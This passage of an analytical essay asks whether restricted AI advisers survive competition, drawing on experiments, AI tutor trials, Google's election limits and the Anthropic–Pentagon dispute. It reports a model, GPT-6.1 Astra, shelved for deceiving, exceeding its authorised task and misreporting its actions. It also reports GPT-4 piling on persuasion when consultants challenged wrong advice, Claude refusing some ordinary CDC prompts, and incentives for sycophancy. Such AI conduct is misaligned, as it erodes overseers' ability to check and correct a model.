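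The subject matter also differed. People describing a failing relationship may want sympathy, while people offered a bonus for an accurate tax estimate have a reason to want the right number. A forced choice among three chatbots can also turn a slight preference into a majority, so the 54.6% does not measure how much people would give up to keep the one they picked.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found a good reason to use an open-ended adviser. Although their ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct one. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected it to drive people apart. It probably helped because even a slanted conversation contains information people had overlooked, and experienced users discount the slant. The more sycophantic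 chatbot lacked this benefit but did not drive people apart either. The effect was no different in moral tasks, although those were small decisions, such as how much of $3 to give away.

Before some of their decisions, participants could also say whether they would rather discuss that task or a later one with the chatbot, and they asked for help less often when the task was moral. This suggests that a restricted moral adviser might lose fewer users to open-ended rivals than a restricted tax adviser would, because fewer people want an AI's view on moral questions. But participants asked for help more often when a task was complex, so they may want more help with questions such as what people owe to future generations, which are much more complex than dividing $3.

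This evidence about restriction is indirect, because sycophancy is a matter of tone and agreement, whereas a restriction limits what an adviser may say. A facts-only adviser can flatter users by selecting convenient facts, and an open-ended adviser can be blunt. The closest either experiment came to a restricted adviser was the neutral chatbot of Ibrahim and colleagues. It resembled an adviser that gives the arguments on all sides without a verdict, but it could still give practical advice. A model also stripped the validating language from each of its replies, which may have made it sound stilted.

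The reason people gave for their choice probably does carry over. An adviser that supplies only facts and calculations is unlikely to make anyone feel understood. One that only asks questions has a better chance, since a good question can show that the user's last answer mattered.

A rule that every answer must be checkable would also leave a company with a reason to flatter users who only check the answers they don't like. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants to keep users from noticing that its AI is less reliable on some topic than advertised. If users check every answer with the same probability, the company does best by making the AI exaggerate, because bold answers look well informed. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, it does best by moving some answers toward what users already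 believed, because those answers attract less scrutiny. This is true even though agreement itself earns the company nothing in the model.

### An adviser that asks instead of answering

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began inside the British government, tested a restricted adviser in an online experiment with 3,793 British and American adults, described in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). Participants worked through four problems that expose common biases, then two moral dilemmas. One group had no AI, and another could use a chatbot if they wished. A third group had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering each question. The last group also had to message a chatbot, but theirs was instructed to withhold answers and ask open-ended questions, such as what the user was assuming or how the problem would look to someone else.

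The answering chatbot helped more than the reflective one on most of the problems that had a better and a worse answer. In one, participants imagined being a taxi driver who had taken the more reliable of two routes to the airport and got stuck behind a truck. Without AI, this bad luck raised the share who would take the worse route next time by 32 percentage points, compared with participants whose imagined journey had gone well. Among those who had to consult the answering chatbot, the increase was 10 points. The reflective chatbot made no significant difference to this bias or to any of the other three, but it avoided the answering chatbot's worst failure, which was to strengthen the bias in a question about magazine subscriptions.

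The result was the opposite for the moral dilemmas. Participants judged whether someone may divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five, and whether someone may push a man off a bridge to stop the train. Far more people approve of diverting the train than of pushing the man, and without AI the gap was about 71 percentage points. Only the reflective chatbot had a significant effect, narrowing the gap by about 14 points. BIT interprets this as a sign that the questions led people to notice what the cases have in common and answer more consistently.

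Consistency is not always an improvement. As BIT points out, a follower of Kant can object to pushing the man because it uses him as a mere means, while diverting the train doesn't use anyone that way. A chatbot whose questions highlight similarities between two cases may lead people to treat them alike, whether or not they should. So nobody can say whether this restricted adviser helped people or steered them in the one place where it clearly changed their answers.

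The experiment's best evidence on whether people would stay with such an adviser is how many participants finished. Of attentive participants, 94% finished without AI, 70% finished when they had to consult the answering chatbot, and 65% finished when they had to consult the reflective one. The median time in both chatbot groups was just under ten minutes. Having to chat and wait for replies therefore seems to have driven away about 24 in every 100 people, and withholding answers only about five more. But participants could not switch between chatbots, and quitting a survey is different from opening a rival's app. The people who quit also differed from those who stayed, and BIT calculates that under worst-case assumptions several of its results could shrink substantially or reverse.

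### Tutors that withhold the answer

AI tutors that give hints but no answers have been studied over a longer period. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers online lessons and exercises, runs one called Khanmigo, which responds to pupils with questions and hints. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed Khanmigo's use for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial maths sessions, while the other grades had their usual remedial lessons.

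Pupils practised on the platform for about half an hour a week but usually didn't use its tutor, Khanmigo. Among the 563 pupils whose second-year messages the researchers could match to exercises, 96% tried it at least once. But the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful.

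Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. About 39% were bare answers to the tutor's own questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, 13% were minimal replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9% had nothing to do with maths. Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge that some of the bare answers may have come from students cooperating with a tutor that asks questions.

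Inconvenience does not explain much of this. For most of the trial, pupils had to click to open the tutor. In January 2026 Khan Academy made it open by default shortly after the page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it.

The trial can't show whether the restriction caused the low use, because it had no version of Khanmigo that gave answers. Pupils may instead have disliked AI tutors in general, or remedial maths. Use was also low on another AI tutoring programme, where pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, according to the news site LA School Report. They were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions. Oreopoulos and Low put most weight on the explanation that struggling pupils seldom seek help unprompted, a familiar problem in education.

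Maths scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasised a larger figure of 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation in the whole programme. Oreopoulos and Low attribute the gains mainly to practice, because the gains resemble those that earlier research found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. The education news outlet Chalkbeat reported that Khan had called the tutor a "non-event" for most students. In the same outlet, Oreopoulos said that the tutor was ready for a keen student but that most students don't use it that way.

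If adults treat a restricted moral adviser as these pupils treated Khanmigo, it would remain available and almost everyone would try it once, but most people would do their moral thinking without it. This might happen even without an open-ended rival. Adults who choose to reflect on their values are presumably keener than twelve-year-olds in compulsory remedial maths, but a proposal for the moral reflection of a whole society also has to work for people who aren't keen.

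A trial at a large Turkish high school compared a restricted and an unrestricted tutor more directly. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, covers nearly a thousand students who took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they sat an exam with no help. During practice, some classes had only books and notes, some had GPT Base, an unguarded tutor that worked much like ChatGPT, and the rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same GPT-4 model but was instructed to give hints without the full solution.

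GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% worse than those who had used only books. Students from the GPT Tutor classes did about as well as the book group, so the restriction prevented the harm, but using AI did not improve their exam marks.

The messages suggest why. In every session, students most often opened a conversation with GPT Base by pasting in the question or asking for the answer. Errors in its reasoning lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on scores on similar exam questions, as one would expect if students had copied the answers without learning the method. Students using GPT Tutor changed their habits, and by the fourth session they most often opened with an attempt at the answer. They also sent far more messages per problem than GPT Base users did. People can evidently learn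 to work within a restriction, at least when the work counts toward their marks and a teacher keeps them off other websites.

Students also seem to have valued the restricted tutor, GPT Tutor, at least as much as the unrestricted one, GPT Base. After each exam, Bastani and colleagues asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up to have the AI's help. GPT Base users offered about 2.2 minutes more than the book group, and GPT Tutor users offered 3.7 minutes more. GPT Tutor users also rated their practice sessions more useful than the book group did, while GPT Base users' ratings did not differ significantly from the book group's.

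This is the most encouraging result for restricted advisers in any of these studies, but it needs a large qualification because students may have valued GPT Tutor for being right. GPT Tutor withheld answers, but its instructions also contained the correct solution to every problem and the teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT Base had neither, and when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. A moral adviser could not have that advantage, because it has no answer key. Each class also had only one of the tutors, so no student chose between them.

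Experience would not necessarily have taught students which tutor to choose, either. GPT Base users did worse on the exam than the book group but did not think they had learned less or performed worse. GPT Tutor users rated their own performance higher than the book group rated its own, though the two groups' marks were similar. If students can misjudge a tutor's effect on an exam they have just taken, the users in the previous section's worked model are even less likely to notice that an adviser has misled them.

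### When a familiar chatbot changes

In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched a successor, GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI soon brought it back for paying subscribers. GPT-5 could discuss the same subjects, so the switch changed the adviser's manner but did not restrict it in the sense used here. It still shows that some people object to losing an adviser whose manner they have grown attached to, even when they are offered a more capable one.

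The protest does not show how many such people there are, because satisfied users have no reason to protest. Conlon and Schwardmann tested GPT-4o against the later GPT-5.2. Participants, who did not know which model they were using, rated GPT-5.2 as more useful and more enjoyable, and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use it again. Three minutes with an unnamed chatbot cannot create the attachment that months of conversation might, so the experiment and the protest probably involved different groups of people. A restricted adviser introduced today would have to both please people trying it for the first time and draw others away from a chatbot that they feel knows them.

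Pressure from users has gone both ways. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn a model update for being too sycophantic. Cheng and Reshidi note that the company partly blamed giving too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. Users had rewarded flattery in individual replies, so a rating of a single reply may be a poor guide to which adviser people would want to keep. The three-turn choice that Ibrahim and colleagues offered has the same weakness.

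Character.AI, a service where people talk with AI characters, made a change much closer to restriction because it limited the kind of conversation users could have. In late 2025 it stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18, who were already used to it, and gave them structured formats such as interactive stories instead. These users had come mainly for entertainment and company, so they are an imperfect guide to how people who want help with moral questions would respond, but few other cases involve so many people losing an open-ended chatbot at once.

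It would be useful to know how many of those teenagers accepted the new formats, how many moved to another company's chatbot, and how many spent less time with AI. Character.AI can learn only the first number from its own records. It can't tell from them whether a teenager who deleted the app switched to a rival or just spent less time with AI, and a teenager who gave a false age to get open-ended chat back may look like a new adult customer. Distinguishing these groups would require surveys of the teenagers or figures from rival services for the same weeks.

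## Do companies and institutions keep the restrictions they choose?

Character.AI restricted its own product, so the change reached every user it knew to be under 18. When a law firm gives its staff a chatbot only for summarising documents, they can still use the open-ended product on their phones. The AI company risks losing customers, while the law firm risks slower work and employees who secretly bypass the rule.

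A company may drop a restriction because of competition, even though it was good for users, or because it served users badly. If competition was the cause, the company would probably relax its restriction after rivals relaxed theirs. If the restriction was mostly a nuisance, it would probably disappear first where it did the least good, whatever rivals were doing. In practice the two causes overlap, since a restriction that annoys users also drives them to competitors.

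### Medical disclaimers

Early chatbots often reminded people who asked about their health that they were talking to an AI, not a doctor. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how much less common these reminders had become. In early 2025 they put 500 common health questions, three times each, to 17 language models released since 2022. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one, and did not count suggestions to see a doctor.

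The 2022 model included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

The decline was less smooth than those averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from only one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had a rate of 57.2%, while the other eight models averaged only about 1%, so most of the industry had nearly stopped by then. But rates also fell within companies. OpenAI's rate fell from 26.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% with GPT-4 and zero with GPT-4.5, and Google's fell to 2.1% with its next Flash model.

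A disclaimer is about the mildest restriction possible, since it adds a sentence and removes nothing from the answer. Developers may have decided that better models needed fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 medical images, and the models that diagnosed more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models were both more accurate and gave fewer disclaimers, so anything else that changed over those years, including competition, could explain the correlation equally well.

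Disclaimers did not consistently last longest where a mistake is most dangerous, as they should have if developers had removed the least useful ones first. Models did give more warnings about scans with serious findings. In answers to written questions, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo attached a disclaimer to 81% of those about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. None of the four models from 2025 attached one to any answer about an emergency.

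The evidence that competition caused the decline in disclaimers is no stronger. Sharma and colleagues suspect that developers put fluent conversation and engagement first, but they could not identify the design changes responsible. Google's 2025 model still gave disclaimers with 68.8% of chest X-rays, while the OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic models from that year gave none. So a company could keep its X-ray disclaimers after its rivals had dropped theirs, at least for a while. The researchers tested the models through the interface for software developers, who can add their own warnings, and the consumer apps may have behaved differently.

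One kind of disclaimer that has lasted is the notice on a help page. In *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, Google still tells people not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. Such a notice may help the company in a dispute, and it doesn't interrupt conversations. But it does little to make users more careful, because few will see it when they ask about a drug.

### Google's limits on election answers

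Google's limits on election answers were a much more serious restriction because they withheld the answer itself. In December 2023, Google announced in *How we're approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* that its experimental AI search and its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, would respond to only some election questions, citing "an abundance of caution". During 2024 it applied similar limits to other products, including image generation and AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

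Google kept its limits on Gemini's political answers after the elections they were meant for. A writer testing Gemini for Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025) found in March 2025 that it still avoided politics, among other subjects. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had updated their models to handle such questions, according to TechCrunch's *Google still limits how Gemini answers political questions* (2025). If anything, Google's AI became more reticent in early 2026. *AI and Elections*, a study by the States United Democracy Center, an American group that supports state election officials, found that from about 2 February Google's AI increasingly responded with only links, especially to election questions.

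The change came in September 2026, two months before the American midterm elections. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026) announced for Google that its AI search features and the Gemini app would give people polling places, registration deadlines and results. The information would come from state and local governments, the Associated Press and Democracy Works, a non-profit that collects official voting data. Richardson did not mention the earlier limits, so Google seems to have replaced them without formally ending them. Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) said the data was available in Search and would come to the Gemini app "soon".

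Google may not have made the same change everywhere. That week Jornal Já, a regional Brazilian news site, reported in *Eleições 2026* (2026) that Gemini was still refusing questions about candidates and the electoral calendar in Brazil and sending people to the electoral court. The site, whose sourcing is unclear, attributed the refusals to Google's own policy, although Brazil's electoral court also forbids chatbots to recommend or rank candidates.

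Google's fear of giving wrong answers explains this history better than competition does. That fear had led it to restrict answers, and official data offered a way to reduce errors without sending voters away. Competition is a rather poor explanation because Google kept its limits for about a year and a half after its main rivals had loosened theirs, while anyone could ask ChatGPT the same question. Competition may still have affected the timing, since OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes building data from the same non-profit into ChatGPT for the same elections.

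The original caution was reasonable, though. Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported a study in which nearly a third of the voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, described a later test of seven chatbots, in which 14% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic suggested that some safeguards may have been inactive because the testers used its developer interface, but the non-profit that ran the test got comparable results on the website. McQue also found chatbots recommending candidates, which better data about polling places would not prevent.

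Google's newer approach comes close to the checkable output described earlier, because a voter can compare a deadline with the official source. But it went wrong that October, when Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of search, named Donald Trump as the winner of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections but sent people who asked about 2020 to the Federal Election Commission. Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, found that Google's Gemini chatbot named Joe Biden as the 2020 winner.

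*Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reports the company's explanation. Google said it checks answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older ones against historical records, but neither check had covered the 2020 election or the 2022 Senate races. By the next day, AI Mode was naming Biden as the winner.

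Some users had already concluded that Google was taking sides. Trump has repeatedly claimed that the 2020 election was rigged, so an adviser that answers questions about the 2016 and 2024 elections but not the 2020 one makes the 2020 result seem doubtful. A restricted moral adviser could steer people in this way by accident, for example by listing the harms of one policy but declining to discuss those of another. Its makers would then have to persuade the public that the silence was a mistake, and might find it simpler to drop the restriction.

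Google has settled for a weaker restriction on divisive questions in general. It says Gemini presents several points of view in a balanced way unless the user asks for a particular one. This resembles the adviser in the earlier table that argues all sides without a verdict, except that any user can switch the restriction off by asking. Such a default might survive competition for that reason, but it would have little effect on someone who wants to hear one side.

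### Safeguards that depend on rivals

A company can also decide in advance when it would give up a restriction. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for severe risks, commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the associated dangers. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

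Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause, which can easily look like an excuse prepared in advance. The clause can also be a sensible strategy, because a credible promise to follow a rival can discourage that rival from going first, much like the threat of retaliation in the repeated game described earlier.

The promise is dangerous when companies misjudge each other. Suppose two developers have clauses like this one, and the first wrongly concludes that the second has released something unsafe. The first relaxes its safeguards, which gives the second a real reason to relax its own. OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger because they include a public announcement, which gives the accused company a chance to reply. However, OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

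A clause like this could not protect a restricted moral adviser in today's market. OpenAI's clause concerns severe harms and applies only if a rival does something that leading developers are supposed to avoid. But nearly every chatbot already offers open-ended advice, so a company that promised to restrict its adviser only as long as its rivals did the same would be free of the promise immediately.

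The same update changed how OpenAI treats persuasion, which is closer to the concern about steering. Fortune reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It would rely instead on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning, and on monitoring how people use its models. OpenAI did not need the clause about rivals to do this, since a company can narrow the list of dangers its safeguards cover before any competitor does.

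### When a company accepts a cost

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It was giving up an expected major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it had been asked to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

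OpenAI had already accepted a delay that summer without waiting for Anthropic, its main rival, to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some work on its models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI said it stopped some training for two weeks after a security incident and delayed some larger runs for longer, restarting a large one on 28 August.

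So competitive pressure does not always override a company's standards, even between the two leading developers. Upholding this one set OpenAI back moderately, however, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The standard also had nothing to do with limiting advice, so a model could pass both evaluations and still argue, flatter and recommend as freely as any other. Customers have their own reasons to want a model that passes, since anyone who lets an AI agent into a company's accounts will be furious if it exceeds its instructions and then lies about it. But users will not complain when an adviser gently pushes their moral views in a direction they find pleasant.

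A closer parallel is ChatGPT's restriction on erotic content, which OpenAI had planned to lift. In March 2026 it indefinitely postponed the erotic mode, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). Investors and staff had raised concerns about safety and strategy, the age-checking system made too many errors, and advisers had warned that the feature could become a "suicide coach". Although some users would presumably have liked the feature, the restriction survived because influential insiders and investors expected trouble from removing it.

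### Restrictions inside organisations

An employer has a practical reason to restrict an adviser even if it never thinks about moral reflection. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues logged all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per consultant, and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

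Many of the consultants questioned GPT-4's answers, as careful professionals should. GPT-4 first responded with more statistics supporting its original conclusion. If a consultant kept pressing, its replies included apologies, compliments and assurances about its effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of appeals to logic, rapport and its own credibility, even when the recommendation was wrong.

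This is awkward for any organisation that relies on human oversight, because trying to check the advice led to more persuasion. The first tactic also resembles what worked best in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where persuasion rose with the number of factual claims. If a tool printed its calculation and then stopped, a consultant could check the figures in a spreadsheet without further persuasion from the tool.

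But the study classified the AI's replies and did not measure how often consultants gave in to a bad recommendation. A good adviser that is right also produces more evidence when challenged. Newer models may behave differently too. The researchers suggest remedies short of restriction: training staff to recognise the tactics, checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral replies and having a second AI criticise the first. A consulting firm might well prefer these because they preserve the advice it is paying for.

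Courts have gone further towards confining AI to particular tasks. In December 2023 the judiciary of England and Wales issued guidance advising judges that AI could be useful for summarising text but recommending against its use for legal research or analysis. Such rules can fail. In 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling that contained serious errors. He later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the policy of his chambers. Neals had explained the policy to staff orally, and he then put it in writing.

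The intern presumably used ChatGPT because it was quick, a common reason for people with work to finish to turn to an open-ended tool. One case does not show how common such breaches are. Counting employees who bring their own AI tools to work would not show this either, because many of their employers have no rule against it, and employees who break a rule have good reason to keep quiet.

Even a low rate of breaches could matter to a group that reflects together. Suppose that each of the ten members of an ethics committee keeps to the restricted adviser with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do so is

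$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

Even with 90% compliance with the rule, then, at least one member brings arguments from an open-ended adviser to the meeting in about two cases out of three, perhaps without saying where they came from. The other members may still weigh those arguments well.

### Why some restrictions last

Causing users little inconvenience does not seem to be enough to keep a restriction in place. Medical disclaimers within answers barely inconvenienced users and nearly vanished, while Google's refusals were much more inconvenient and lasted for years. It matters more whether someone with power over the product expects to suffer if the restriction is removed. Google had reason to fear blame for a wrong answer about an election, and OpenAI's investors had reason to fear a scandal over its erotic mode. The disclaimer that remains on Google's help page protects Google at least as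 much as it protects users. However, these are only a handful of cases that journalists and researchers noticed, and companies may have dropped many minor restrictions without anyone recording it.

Professional duty can have a similar effect on an organisation. A judge is responsible for a ruling no matter who drafted it. The restriction failed in the New Jersey case, but the lawyers involved had the means and the motive to check the ruling's citations, and they found the errors. The judge responded by tightening the rule.

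A restricted adviser for moral reflection would have fewer such defenders. If an unrestricted rival talks someone into neglecting future generations, no patient is hurt and no opposing lawyer finds a false citation. The people who lose most may not have been born yet, so they cannot complain to the company or switch to a competitor. The restricted adviser would have better prospects in an institution whose members already accept rules about what may influence them, as jurors do when a judge forbids them to research a case on their own.

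## Would states keep restricted advisers, and could rivals agree to?

A state can restrict its own advisers, but it can also refuse restrictions that a supplier tries to impose, as the United States did in 2026. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but still barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

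Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to run them. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said that the limits had large grey areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with a company or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one.

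On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

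OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", yet OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two limits and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. The contract's wording is weaker than the list, because it rules out independent control of weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But OpenAI runs the model on its own cloud, with its own safety filters, and says this lets the company verify how the military uses the model. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the public gets no such proof.

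Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Claude by September. Staff were using ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, said it had been a mistake in any case to rely on a single model. A customer with several suppliers does not have to accept any one supplier's conditions.

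Many people took Anthropic's side. Claude became the most downloaded app in the country the day after the ban, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), and one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% that Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In Change Research's poll of 1,541 registered voters, *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. Democrats favoured Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

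The courts have also split. In August a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, and set aside one of two designations. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a different law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

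### Limits on use and limits on advice

Anthropic's conditions limited what the Pentagon could do with Claude, not what Claude could tell anyone, so the case doesn't show that states won't tolerate restricted advisers. Amodei described the conditions in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) as exceptions for "high-level usage areas" that left operational decisions to the military. An officer could still have asked Claude whether to attack a town and received a recommendation, a long argument for it and some reassurance. A facts-only adviser, meanwhile, could pass target coordinates to an autonomous weapon without breaking its rule, since coordinates are facts.

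The dispute was also about who sets the limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that the other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. His objection would not apply to a government that chose a facts-only adviser for its own cabinet, because that government would not be giving anyone a veto.

A supplier that tried to restrict advice would probably meet more resistance than Anthropic did. Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract, and the company could not see the military's prompts or change a model after delivery. A restriction on advice would have to be built into the model or a filter around it, so officials would encounter it in their ordinary work. This happened on a small scale in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic fixed the problem, but the government's lawyers repeatedly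 brought it up in court.

The appeals court's reasoning could make this worse for suppliers. Under the law it applied, a supply chain risk includes the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A company that trained its model to withhold recommendations, against the Pentagon's wishes, might fit that description even if its motives were good. The dissenting judge thought the law should not reach a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions.

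The people who rushed to download Claude were rewarding a company for limiting the military's use of its AI. The Claude they used themselves argued and advised as freely as before, so the rush doesn't show that people want a restricted adviser either.

A remark by one official in Vincent's report may be better evidence. The official paid for Claude privately and said that twenty minutes with it at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, which could not run agents or read an inbox. Those systems were less capable, not restricted in the advice they gave. But if a government did restrict its official adviser, some of its staff would presumably use another one at home.

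### A race in which caution costs speed

States may also give up a restriction because they expect their rivals to. In the two games described earlier, each side either kept its restriction or dropped it. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a Future of Humanity Institute paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models rivals who choose how cautious to be. The rivals are teams racing to build the first transformative AI, but the model's logic applies to other competitions too.

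There are $n$ teams. Team $i$ has a capability $c_i$, drawn at random from between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of

$$c_i - s_i$$

wins, so caution costs speed. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s_i$, and otherwise there is a disaster that leaves everyone with 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e=1$ a team finds losing as bad as disaster, and at $e=0$ it doesn't mind who wins.

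Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If everyone else chooses safety $s$, a team that goes slightly lower, by $\varepsilon$, raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $es$ more than losing, so the gain is $es\varepsilon/\mu$. The cost is that its AI is less safe by $\varepsilon$ if it wins, which happens with probability $1/n$. Gain and cost balance when

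$$s = \frac{\mu}{ne},$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More rivals and more enmity therefore both mean less caution.

Now suppose that everyone knows all the capabilities, and that the strongest team leads the second by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses a safety level of $s$, the second team can overtake it by choosing just under $s-\Delta$, which would also be its chance of ending up with a safe AI. If the second team accepts defeat, its expected payoff is $s(1-e)$. It accepts defeat as long as $s$ is no higher than $\Delta/e$, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win. This limit shrinks with the lead, so a leader that is barely ahead has to take almost any risk to stay there.

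The table gives the average chance that the winning AI is safe when $\mu = 1$.

| Rivals | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 33% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised that a race becomes more dangerous when rivals know each other's progress. Rivals who know they are neck and neck also know that a small cut in safety will decide the race.

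Applied to advisers, the model's $s$ is how tightly a government restricts the advice it takes, and $c$ is everything else that makes it strong. The most important result concerns $\mu$, which measures how far existing differences between rivals outweigh whatever they can gain by taking risks. In the first version of the model, two complete enemies both choose full safety once $\mu$ reaches 2. So if a less restricted adviser adds little to a country's strength compared with its industry, population and army, neither side gains enough to switch to one. As in the earlier games, such a small advantage is more plausible for moral reflection than for advice on how to win a war, and a government that uses one system for both might not separate them.

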